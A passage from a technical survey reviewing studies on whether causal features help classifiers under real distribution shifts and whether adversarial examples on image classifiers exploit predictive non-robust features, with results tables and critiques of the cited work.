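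A network may still contain the core feature even if retraining its last layer fails. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, 2022) lists "test set inseparability" as a separate failure mode. A developer with labelled test data can check for it by training a new last layer on part of those data and scoring it on the rest. If even that layer does badly, reweighting the existing features will not help much.

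Some of the experiments above show roughly where in a network the problem lies. On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy to 92.9%, about the same as training the whole network on balanced backgrounds, so bad weighting in that layer accounts for nearly all of the failure. On Dominoes, standard training lowered the core half's share of the effect from 95.6% to 69.9%, and retraining the last layer recovered a little under half of that loss. Chew and Wang recovered most of the rest by retraining the pooling step as well. Neither result separates statistical from geometric skew, because balanced data remove both. In a CIFAR-10 control with neither skew, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the network was still somewhat vulnerable to changes in the coloured lines, and they suspect other causes specific to how neural networks learn.

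## Tests of causal features on real distribution shifts

The theorem behind causal features assumes that the data include every direct cause of the label and that interventions on everything else can be arbitrarily large. Real shifts may not meet these assumptions. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether causal features help in practice, using tabular data about people. Each column has a plain meaning, such as age or schooling, so researchers can look up whether it causes the label.

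### Sixteen prediction tasks

The 16 tasks come from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In each one, a classifier learns from some environments and is tested on a different one. For example, the classifier that predicts who earns more than $56,000 learns from people in the United States outside New England and is tested on people in New England. The one that predicts unemployment learns from people who finished high school and is tested on people who did not. The one that predicts deaths in intensive care learns from patients with other kinds of insurance and is tested on those with Medicare, the public scheme that mainly covers people over 65.

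Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, using published research and a doctor's advice. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly influences the label and it is hard to argue that the label influences it. The "arguably causal" set adds features that plausibly influence the label, including those that the label may influence in turn. They called a feature anticausal only if they were equally sure that the label influences it. The table shows the result for diabetes. In this task, classifiers are trained on white respondents to a US health survey and tested on respondents of other races.

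| Group | Features in the diabetes task |
|---|---|
| Causal (4) | Education, having smoked at least 100 cigarettes, sex, marital status |
| Arguably causal (13 more) | Income, body mass index, current smoking, diet, alcohol, exercise, recent physical and mental health, use of doctors |
| Anticausal (6) | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, time since the last cholesterol check, past stroke, heart disease, health insurance |
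| Other (2) | State, year of the survey |

Several of these choices are debatable. Marital status counts as a cause because research has linked marital stress to diabetes. Obesity is a well-known risk factor but counts as only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can make people gain weight. Health insurance counts as an effect because the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get insured.

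Nastl and Hardt trained classifiers on the causal features, the arguably causal features and all features. The methods included XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, several kinds of neural network, and methods designed for distribution shifts. For tasks with several training environments, they also tried invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and four other methods motivated by causal theory. They tried 50 settings for each method and chose among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. The main comparison used about 42,000 trained classifiers.

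They used two measures. One was accuracy in the new environment, and the other was the shift gap:

shift gap = accuracy in the new environment − accuracy in the training environments.

A shift gap of −0.05 means a classifier lost five percentage points of accuracy. The second measure matters because a classifier could be less accurate everywhere and still be more stable.

### All features did best

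In all 16 tasks, the classifiers with all features were the most accurate in both the training environments and the new one, to within the error bars. The classifiers with the arguably causal features were also more accurate than those with the causal features in every task.

Causal features did not make accuracy more stable either. In seven tasks, classifiers using all features lost significantly less accuracy under the shift than those using only causal features. The reverse happened only in predicting deaths in intensive care, where the causal classifiers gave every patient the same prediction. In 15 tasks, the accuracy loss with all features was indistinguishable from the loss with the arguably causal features.

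Five tasks had anticausal features. Classifiers that used only these features did no better than always predicting the more common label, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding the anticausal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks. A feature that is unreliable alone can therefore help in combination with others, as the effect X₂ did in the earlier worked example when its strength changed only moderately.

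Nastl and Hardt could run the causal methods on eight tasks, and in each one the methods did no better than standard methods trained on the arguably causal features. Algorithms that infer causes from data also helped little. The invariant prediction method of Peters and colleagues identified causes in one of six tasks, and the classic PC algorithm did so in four of 14. For diabetes, the only cause the PC algorithm returned was high blood pressure, which Nastl and Hardt had classified as an effect.

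### Missing causes

The causal sets are small. For deaths in intensive care, the set has five of the 7,491 features: age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. A doctor could hardly predict who would die from these alone, and the vital signs are only in the arguably causal set. In seven of the 16 tasks, classifiers with causal features did little more than predict the more common label. Much of their disadvantage may therefore come from missing information rather than unstable causes.

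Nastl and Hardt included the arguably causal set because they anticipated this objection. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on eight of the tasks, with five randomly chosen settings for each method. The table gives average accuracy in the new environments. Group DRO and VREx are methods meant to even out performance across groups or environments.

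| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Simple neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

For XGBoost, moving from the causal to the arguably causal set added 6.8 points, while adding all the remaining features brought only another 0.3. Three of the five methods did slightly better with the arguably causal set than with all features. The results are therefore strong evidence against using only the features that are certain to be causes. They are much weaker evidence against using all plausible causes, but they give no good reason to leave out the other features.

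Even the full tables omit important causes. The diabetes task doesn't include age, one of the strongest risk factors for type 2 diabetes, so the theorem's first premise fails for that task however the 25 features are sorted. Age also raises blood pressure, as Nastl and Hardt note when discussing another task, so blood pressure, a supposedly anticausal feature, may help prediction partly by indicating age.

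Nastl and Hardt also checked whether errors in their sorting could explain the results. Removing any one feature from a causal set never gave better accuracy than using all features in the new environment, except in the ASSISTments task. They also trained classifiers on 500 random subsets of features in each of 14 tasks, and again only ASSISTments had subsets that did significantly better than the full set. These checks rule out a single misplaced feature as the explanation, but not a larger error. The income task, for example, has 23 features and about eight million possible subsets, so 500 random ones are unlikely to include the true set of causes.

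In ASSISTments, the classifier predicts whether a pupil will answer a question correctly in an online learning tool, and the new environment consists of ten schools that were not in the training data. The classifier was more accurate there without the feature for the skill the question tested, such as rounding. The skill is about as clear a cause of the answer as any feature in the study, but how often each skill comes up varies greatly between schools. Nastl and Hardt leave the result unexplained. The training data may have had too few examples of some skills for the classifier to learn how hard they are. If so, the feature could lower accuracy even if the relation between skill and success were stable, because the theorem concerns ideal predictors, not ones that learn from limited data.

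### Mild shifts

Part of the fall in accuracy is unrelated to features. If diabetes is more common in the new environment, a classifier that predicts "no diabetes" for everyone becomes less accurate, even though it uses no features. The table compares this drop with the drop for a neural network that Reddy and colleagues tuned.

| Task | Drop if everybody gets the same answer | Drop for the neural network |
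|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 4.7 points | 4.4 points |
| Income | 7.7 points | 1.5 points |
| Unemployment | 1.8 points | 1.2 points |

Nastl and Hardt report the first figure for diabetes. The other two are inferred from Reddy and colleagues' results for IRM. IRM had the same scores in every run, evidently because it always predicted the more common label.

The shift gap is therefore a poor measure of whether features are stable. A classifier with little information mostly predicts the more common label, so its accuracy falls when that label becomes less common. For income, the network's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 81.5%, while the accuracy of predicting the same label for everybody fell from 67.9% to 60.2%. A causal set with few informative features would do badly on this measure even if its relation to income were the same in New England.

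The effect of feature choice on accuracy also varies between tasks. In Nastl and Hardt's plots, accuracy in the new environment spans about 20 percentage points across feature sets for income, but only about one point for diabetes and for unemployment, so no choice of features is likely to help much on those two tasks.

The theorem guarantees an advantage for causal features only in the worst case. Nastl and Hardt do not dispute it, but they argue that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs. In their simulations, causal features did better than all features only when the shift was strong and affected only the effects of the label. Similarly, the causal predictor in the worked example did better only if the strength of the effect changed a lot.

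They also suggest why using all features might work. If two environments contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, they argue, the best classifier for one is also the best for the other. This is true if the proportions differ only by feature, so that people with the same features have the same chance of each label in both environments. It fails if the proportions also differ by label. For example, the environments of Coloured MNIST contain the same kinds of pictures in different proportions, but the best way to use colour in one is the opposite of the best way in another.

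Nastl and Hardt give a medical example in which the shift might not be mild. Researchers built a model to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. In the hospital records, patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals sent them to intensive care. If doctors used the model to send such patients home, asthma would indicate a higher risk of death instead of a lower one. Removing non-causal features would not solve this, since asthma is a causal feature that affects survival through treatment. The model would need information about which treatment a patient will get.

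### Changes in hidden confounding

Reddy and colleagues argue that changes in hidden confounding explain why using all features works so well. When a hidden confounder U, which influences both the features X and the label Y, becomes more or less common, the relation between X and Y can change even though every causal mechanism stays the same.

A state's economic policies may affect both a household's income and its chance of receiving food stamps, a US benefit that helps people buy food. For example, among households with a certain low income, 20% might receive food stamps in strict states and 60% in generous ones. A classifier trained to predict which households receive food stamps would learn a rate of 40% if its training data contained equally many of these households from each group of states. If 90% of such households in the new environment live in generous states, the true rate there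 is 56%. A feature that indicates how generous the state is, such as whether a household has public health coverage, could help the classifier adjust, even if it has no effect on whether the household receives food stamps.

Reddy and colleagues demonstrate a more extreme version with simulated data. Y increases with X in every environment, but a hidden confounder differs so much between environments that a straight line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards. IRM, VREx and Group DRO also produced a downward slope. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its average, corrected the direction, and adding a feature that reflects the confounder worked even better.

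The mechanism explains why a feature that is neither a cause nor an effect can improve accuracy in a new environment. Nastl and Hardt found such features when they removed non-causal features one at a time. For example, when they removed the survey year, which carries information about the state of the economy, accuracy in predicting income in the new environment fell significantly.

The evidence that hidden confounding accounts for the 16 tasks is weaker. Reddy and colleagues support the claim with a formula about mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Ŷ be the prediction, Z the network's representation of the input and E the environment. They state that under hidden confounding, if the features all cause the label or are all caused by it,

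I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Z; Y | E) − I(Z; Y | Ŷ).

The first term on the right is what the representation reveals about the label within each environment, and the second is what the prediction fails to use. They conclude that a classifier should learn relations specific to each environment instead of only invariant ones. For the case where features cause the label, the proof uses two inequalities, I(Z; E | Y) ≥ I(Z; E) and I(Y; E) ≥ I(Y; E | Z). But by the definition of mutual information,

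I(Z; E | Y) − I(Z; E) = I(Y; E | Z) − I(Y; E).

The first inequality makes this quantity at least zero and the second makes it at most zero, so both can hold only if it is exactly zero, which hidden confounding does not guarantee. The proof for the reverse case has the same problem.

Their measurements on real data are also doubtful. They estimate how much the relation between features and label changes across environments, I(Y; E | X), and get values of about 1.9 to 2.1 for seven of eight tasks. A label with two values carries at most one bit of information, so the true value cannot exceed 1. Even correct estimates would not identify the cause of the change, since the mechanism itself could also have changed, for example through new rules on who may receive food stamps.

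### Reported gains from causal features

Two other projects report that causal information improves performance under shifts. *CAFE* (Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses it to build new features automatically, for example by multiplying two columns or taking the logarithm of one. The system first estimates a causal graph from the data and groups the features into direct causes of the label, indirect causes and others. Three programs trained by trial and error then choose a group, an operation and, if the operation needs one, a second group. They get a reward when a new feature improves validation accuracy, and a larger one if the system draws on likely causes.

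The system did significantly better than competing methods on 14 of 15 datasets. In the best case, its performance dropped four times less under distribution shift than that of a similar system without the causal graph. The system can still use non-causal features, and it selects some features purely for how well they predict the label. Malarkkan and colleagues present this flexibility as a strength because the estimated graph may be wrong. Their result is therefore compatible with Nastl and Hardt's. A rough idea of the causes may help in deciding which combinations of features to try, even if discarding all non-causal features does harm.

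Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care*, trained a network to predict six outcomes in intensive care, including kidney injury, sepsis and death. They used patients aged 75 or under for training and tested the network on about 52,000 aged 76 or over. For each outcome, the system selected between 17 and 27 of 39 variables as direct causes and used only those. On the older patients, it matched or beat IRM, VREx and Group DRO in most comparisons, although those methods used all 39 variables. But it did even better when Cheng and colleagues continued training it with all 39 variables.

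The selected variables are also not causes in the usual sense. Cheng and colleagues count a variable as a cause of an outcome if changing it changes the network's prediction, and they assume that outcomes never influence the variables. For kidney injury, one of the selected "causes" is creatinine, a waste product that doctors use to diagnose the injury because it builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Creatinine is therefore anticausal under the definitions used here. The experiment shows that a network can do well on older patients with about half of the variables, but it does not show that causal features generalise better than others.

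### Benchmarks and accuracy

The same disagreement exists for images. Nastl and Hardt recount that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared methods for generalising to new environments, including IRM and VREx, on a range of image datasets and found none systematically better than standard training. Gardner and colleagues (2023), who assembled most of the tables that Nastl and Hardt used, found much the same for tabular data.

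Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why methods that look for invariant features often do worse than standard training. The training environments usually do not determine which features are invariant, and even when they do, those features may predict the label poorly in the target environment. The comparisons show that, on these datasets, the available methods for removing unstable features do not reliably outperform standard training, but neither reason implies that standard classifiers avoid spurious features.

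Other studies compare accuracy on familiar data with accuracy on shifted data across many classifiers. Miller and colleagues (2021) found that on many image datasets the two rise together, so closely that the classifiers lie near a straight line after a suitable rescaling. On such datasets, a developer can expect a classifier that does better on ordinary held-out data to do better after the shift. But the correlation does not explain why accuracy drops. If all the classifiers lose 20 points after the shift, the cause could be a spurious feature they all use or blurrier pictures.

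Teney and colleagues (2022), however, found real datasets on which the classifiers that did better on familiar data did worse on shifted data. They argued that earlier studies could miss such cases by comparing classifiers that were too similar. Their examples show that choosing a classifier by its held-out accuracy can mean rejecting the best one for the new environment, but not how common this is. Nastl and Hardt might have missed some cases because they chose each method's settings by accuracy in the training environments. They are less likely to have missed a large advantage of causal features, since they trained and tested classifiers on those features separately.

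Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) question whether datasets on which accuracies before and after the shift rise together test for spurious features. In Coloured MNIST, for example, if only 20% of the test pictures had the wrong colour, instead of 90%, a classifier using colour alone would score 80% and one using shape alone 75%. Classifiers that relied more on colour would then do better both in training and after the shift, so a method that successfully removed colour would appear to fail, even though colour would be just as unstable as before.

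A causal method that does worse on such a benchmark may therefore do better when a correlation reverses. But the benchmark can still be a useful guide to practice, because Nastl and Hardt's environments are real regions, schools and groups of patients. If most shifts that developers face are like these, standard training on all features is a sensible choice, and a benchmark made only of reversals would exaggerate the danger of doing so. Nastl and Hardt think advocates of causal methods should now find real datasets on which those methods succeed. They mention promising results by others on Beery and colleagues' wildlife-camera pictures.

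A developer who can label some cases from the new environment can use them to find out what kind of shift has occurred. Kostin and colleagues describe an example with two causes and two symptoms of skin cancer, where one symptom looks different in a population with another skin tone and the other may too. Using only the causes is the safe choice, but a classifier that also uses the second symptom does better if that symptom has not changed. A few labelled patients from the new population can show whether it has.

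For linear predictors, Kostin and colleagues prove how many cases this takes. If there are M candidate sets of features and the best one beats the others by at least Δ in squared error, the required number is roughly proportional to

log(M) / Δ,

provided that there are plenty of training data and the inputs have not changed too much. With half the difference, the developer needs about twice as many labelled cases, and they prove that no method can do substantially better. Large shifts tend to make the differences between candidates large, so causal knowledge is most useful under large shifts. Under mild shifts the candidates perform almost equally well, and finding the best one takes many more labelled cases for little gain.

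## Whether adversarial examples exploit predictive features

In the 16 tasks that Nastl and Hardt studied, classifiers did best when they used every predictive feature, but nobody had chosen the shifts in those tasks to cause errors, as an attacker does when altering a picture. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial examples can exploit features that really predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. On this view, the classifier errs because the attacker has altered a feature that is normally worth using. Researchers had long tended to treat adversarial examples as flaws of the trained model, caused for instance by overfitting, that better training would eventually remove.

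### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let f(x) be a feature, scaled so that its mean is 0 and its variance 1. Ilyas and colleagues call the feature useful if it correlates with the label:

𝔼[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives an attack:

𝔼[min over allowed changes δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

The minimum represents an attacker who knows the image and its label and picks the change that most reduces the feature's agreement with the label. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero, but fails the second for every γ of zero or more.

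A tiny change to each pixel can reverse a strong correlation. Suppose that pictures have 2,500 pixels, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. Each pixel is on average 0.01 brighter than mid-grey in class +1 and 0.01 darker in class −1, with independent random variation of standard deviation 0.1. A single pixel indicates the right class only about 54% of the time. But the average of all the pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.1/√2,500 = 0.002 within each class, so it almost always falls on the right side of mid-grey, and its correlation with the label is 0.98. If an attacker darkens every pixel of class +1 pictures by 0.02 and brightens every pixel of class −1 pictures by 0.02, the average moves just as far to the wrong side, and the correlation becomes −0.98. The same attack would barely affect a large patch that is 0.3 brighter than mid-grey in one class and 0.3 darker in the other,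 since the 0.3 would only shrink to 0.28.

For linear features like these, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives the correlation under attack as the ordinary correlation minus ε·s, where ε is the limit on the attacker's change and s is the most the feature can move per unit of change. In the example, ε is 0.02 and s is about 98, so the correlation under attack is about 0.98 − 0.02 × 98 = −0.98.

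Standard training ignores how easily someone could alter a feature. Adversarial training changes the objective to

𝔼[max over allowed changes δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y)],

where f is now the whole classifier. In practice, the developer attacks each training picture as training proceeds and trains on the result, so features that an attacker can reverse stop being worth using. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a case with two normally distributed classes, where the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two measures of distance. The limit on the attacker counts brightness, while the classifier judges a change relative to how much the data normally vary in that direction. Adversarial training blends the two measures.

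Goh points out that a feature can meet the definition of useful and non-robust even if its only useful part is robust. For example, suppose a robust feature always equals the label and an attack can shift it by at most 0.1, while a useless feature has variance 1 and an attack can shift it by 3. Their sum, divided by √2 to restore unit variance, has a correlation of 0.71 with the label, which falls to about −1.5 under attack. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all natural data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that the definition admits such mixtures and rely on their experiments to exclude them.

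### The robustified dataset

In the first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they then took a second, randomly chosen picture and adjusted its pixels until it produced almost the same activations in the network's last hidden layer as the first. They gave the adjusted picture the first picture's label. Features that this network uses should therefore match the label, while anything left over from the second picture should be unrelated to it. As a control, they built another dataset the same way from a network with standard training.

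They then trained new networks on each dataset in the standard way and tested them on the original test pictures. Here ε is the length of the change to a picture, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its 3,072 colour values. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the values, alters each one by less than 1% of its range.

| Training | No attack | Attack, ε = 0.25 | Attack, ε = 0.5 |
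|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, robustified pictures | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, control pictures | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Standard training on robustified images gave considerable robustness, so adversarial examples depend on the training data as well as the training method.

Later work has weakened this result but not overturned it. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with attacks that may change every colour value by up to a fixed amount. With a limit of 3/255 of the range, a network trained on robustified pictures had 42.2% accuracy under attack, compared with 83.2% for an adversarially trained network. At 8/255, the accuracies were 2.0% and 61.6%. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*,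 Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) report 12.4% for training on robustified pictures at 4/255 under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, and conclude that robust features may not be enough for a robust classifier.

Crawford and colleagues explain the shortfall differently. They applied the procedure a second time, to the network trained on robustified pictures. The new pictures resembled the random ones they had started from, as they do when the source is a standard network, and did not look like their labels. The network evidently relied on non-robust features again. A robust feature such as the outline of a wing can be a combination of many non-robust ones, so including the wing in a dataset does not ensure that a network uses the wing as a whole. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had already described the two kinds of feature as entangled.

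### Images relabelled to match the attack

The second experiment is the better known. It tests whether the attacker's changes alone contain enough information to teach a new network the task:

1. Train a network on the original pictures in the standard way.
2. For each training picture, choose a target class and make a small change so that the network predicts that class. The limit on CIFAR-10 was ε = 0.5.
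3. Label the changed picture with the target class. To a person, the result is a picture of a dog with the label "frog".
4. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels only.
5. Test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

In one version, Ilyas and colleagues chose each target at random. In the other, the target was always the next class on the list, so all cats were labeled "deer" and all dogs "frog". They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broader ones such as dogs, birds and insects.

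| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed pictures, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed pictures, fixed target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If adversarial changes were only quirks of the first network, a second network that learned from them should have done no better on ordinary photographs than random guessing, which would score 10% on CIFAR-10.

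The fixed version is the stronger test, although its scores are lower. With random targets, the visible dog is unrelated to the label, so the new network gains nothing from using it, but with fixed targets the dog predicts "frog" perfectly in training. A network that learned this rule would label every dog in the test set a frog and get every picture wrong. To score 43.7%, the new network must often have relied on the faint changes even when the visible animal indicated another class.

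Ilyas and colleagues measured this preference by also scoring the answers against the shifted labels. They repeated the procedure with an adversarially trained network in step 1. Small changes to the input can rarely alter such a network's predictions.

| Network attacked in step 2 | Random target | Fixed target, correct labels | Fixed target, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
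| Adversarially trained | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

The new network learned the shifted labels from the visible animals, as a person would, when the changes came from the robust network, but with changes from the standard network, its predictions matched the changes more often than the animals.

The features also predict the classes of photographs outside the original dataset. On CIFAR-10.1, a later test set of similar pictures, the networks scored 55% after training with random targets and 44% with fixed ones. Crawford and colleagues repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% and 33.4%. The figures depend on the set-up, but the effect has been replicated. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* proves that, for a network with one hidden layer trained on samples at right angles to each other, adversarial changes contain enough information about the classes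 to learn from.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random version on five sets of medical images. Networks trained only on the relabelled images reached a balanced accuracy, which counts each class equally, of 59.2% on tissue samples with nine classes, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays with two classes, where guessing would give 50%.

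Mouton and colleagues also tested how networks cope with blur, noise, altered contrast and other corruptions:

| Pictures | Training | Original test pictures | Corrupted test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples | Standard | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue samples | Adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | Standard | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Mouton and colleagues attribute the standard networks' larger losses to non-robust features. That is plausible, since blur and noise destroy faint patterns. But adversarial training also makes a network more tolerant of altered pictures in general, and they did not compare it with training on corrupted pictures. They also did not test shifts between hospitals or scanners.

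The fixed version also implies a way to sabotage training data, as Nakkiran notes. Someone could change every picture slightly towards the next class and keep the correct labels, and every picture and label would still look correct to an inspector. By the symmetry of the labels, a network trained on these pictures should put 43.7% of ordinary test pictures in the class before the right one, such as cats classified as birds.

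### Leakage of robust features

With random targets, some of the learning may come from robust features. Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attack can shift by only 0.1. If the targets are random, half the cats are labelled "dog" and half the dogs "cat", so at first the feature is unrelated to the label. The attack then adds 0.1 to the feature in every picture labelled "cat" and subtracts 0.1 in every picture labelled "dog". This creates a weak correlation in the right direction, from which a new network can learn to tell cats from dogs. With fixed targets, every dog is labelled "cat" and the attack moves the feature only from −1 to −0.9, so the feature is still strongly correlated with the wrong label.

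Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage using the ten features of a linear classifier trained to be robust on CIFAR-10. A new linear classifier limited to those features was 23.5% accurate after training on the random-target pictures and 6.8% accurate after training on the fixed-target ones. Guessing would be 10% accurate, so leakage accounts for part of the random-target result and apparently none of the fixed-target one.

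Goh compares the 23.5% with an accuracy of 88%, but the 88% appears to be the restricted ImageNet result. Goh used CIFAR-10, where the corresponding accuracy is 63.3%, so the leak is a larger share of the total than Goh's comparison suggests. The 23.5% is also a lower bound, since a deep network could exploit robust features that a linear one cannot. Ilyas and colleagues got 25.2% by attacking a robust network, which is consistent with a leak of about this size. Mouton and colleagues used only random targets, so their results need the same caution.

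### Learning from another network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the pictures are unaltered. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, and it scored 63.1% on test pictures. He then labelled the 18,768 training pictures it got wrong with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these pictures scored 49.7% on the correctly labelled test set. In another experiment, a network trained to read digits assigned digit labels to pictures of clothes. A new network trained on the clothes with those labels read real digits with 91% accuracy.

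Wallace concludes that the relabelled datasets are a case of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another by training on its outputs. Ilyas and colleagues reply that this is close to their own claim. A half-trained network might label a horse on grass as a frog because frogs often appear against green. A second network trained on this mistake learns to associate green with frogs, which helps it classify real frogs. Imitation improves accuracy on new pictures only if the features passed on predict the label.

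The reply answers most of the objection, but Wallace's result still limits what the experiments prove. A green background is a robust feature, since a tiny change cannot turn it brown. Learning from labels that look wrong therefore does not by itself show that a classifier uses non-robust features. The evidence for those features has to come from the fixed-target pictures, in which the visible content points to the wrong class.

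*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) offers an alternative, geometric explanation that doesn't require the attacker's changes to contain predictive features. In a simplified version, all natural pictures lie on a flat sheet. The first network's boundary between "cat" and "guacamole" stays close to the sheet, passing a distance ε below the cats and ε above the guacamoles. An attacker fools the network by pushing a cat down by 2ε, across the boundary. The relabelled training set consists of cats at depth 2ε labelled "guacamole" and guacamoles at height 2ε labelled "cat". If the new network's boundary also stays close to its training pictures, it passes just above the lowered cats and just below the raised guacamoles. An unaltered cat lies on the sheet, above this boundary, so the new network classifies it as "cat".

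In this model, distance from the sheet does not help predict the class of natural photographs, because it is zero for all of them, yet the new network classifies them correctly. The fixed-target result therefore does not strictly prove that the changes contain predictive features. But the model depends on an assumption about where the second boundary settles. It also does not obviously explain Nakkiran's finding that some adversarial examples teach a new network the task and others do not.

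### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a network other than the one it was made for. Nakkiran looked for examples that do not transfer. A standard attack adjusts the picture x′ to lower the target network's loss on the wrong class t. Nakkiran's attack lowers

ℓ(f(x′), t) + average over i of ℓ(fᵢ(x′), y),

where f is the target network, y is the correct class and f₁ to f₁₀ are ten other networks of the same type, trained from different random starting points. The second term rewards changes that leave the other ten networks right. If a change worked by altering a feature that all the networks use, it would fool them too, so the search has to find something peculiar to the target.

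Nakkiran then tested the examples on a newly trained eleventh network and repeated the fixed-target experiment. The table gives results for attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8/255, and for attacks that could make a change of length up to 2.5.

| Attack | Fools target | Fools fresh network | Retrained network, correct labels | Retrained network, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
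| Standard, 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, length 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, length 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new attack fooled its target network almost as often as the standard attack, but a new network trained on its examples learned nothing useful about ordinary pictures. That network learned only to match the visible animals to the shifted labels.

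Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept the finding and say they never meant to deny that adversarial examples can be bugs. They claim that fixing such bugs will not remove the vulnerability, because predictive non-robust features would remain. They add that the result strengthens the link between transfer and learning, since training on the examples that did not transfer between models also did not produce classifiers that generalized.

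They also cite the 43.7% and 16.2% as evidence that networks rely more on the faint changes than on the visible animals. But this depends on the attack. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with standard attacks at 8/255, the retrained network's predictions matched the visible animals more often (40.4%) than the faint changes (23.7%).

Crawford and colleagues confirmed the main contrast. With examples built not to transfer, accuracy fell from 62.0% to 11.3% for random targets and from 33.4% to 7.8% for fixed ones. They also found that these examples often stopped working after the small random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. After these changes, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label. Only 3.9% of those built not to transfer did so, and 85.7% went back to the correct label.

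There are therefore two kinds of adversarial example. Some manipulate features that predict the label on new pictures, and others exploit blind spots of one trained network. Crawford and colleagues estimated how often a standard attack finds each kind. For every successful attack on one network, they measured how much the outputs of four sister networks changed between the original picture and the altered one. They divided this change by the usual difference in outputs between natural pictures of the two classes, so 0 means no change and 1 means a full change of class. The table gives the share of successful examples that scored below 0.10, which probably exploit blind spots.

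| Largest change to a colour value | Standard training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

The smallest successful changes mostly exploit blind spots, and larger ones mostly manipulate features that the sister networks share. But Nakkiran's attack found a blind spot for nearly every picture even at 8/255, so standard attacks of that size evidently use the shared features because they are easier to find.

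The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware training, which optimizes for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change a little, removed many of the blind spots. But altering the shared features still took a change of about 0.013 of the brightness range, the same as after standard training, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

Crawford and colleagues' measure counts a feature as predictive if the sister networks respond to it. All five networks had the same architecture, data and training method, so a flaw that this combination always produces would also count as a predictive feature. The retraining experiments are better evidence on this point because they test accuracy on natural pictures.

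### Vulnerability from label noise

Nakkiran also built a task in which, by any sensible definition, no non-robust features exist. Every picture is all white (+1) or all black (−1), apart from random noise of at most 0.1 in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A rule based on average brightness therefore withstands any change of up to 0.9 per pixel.

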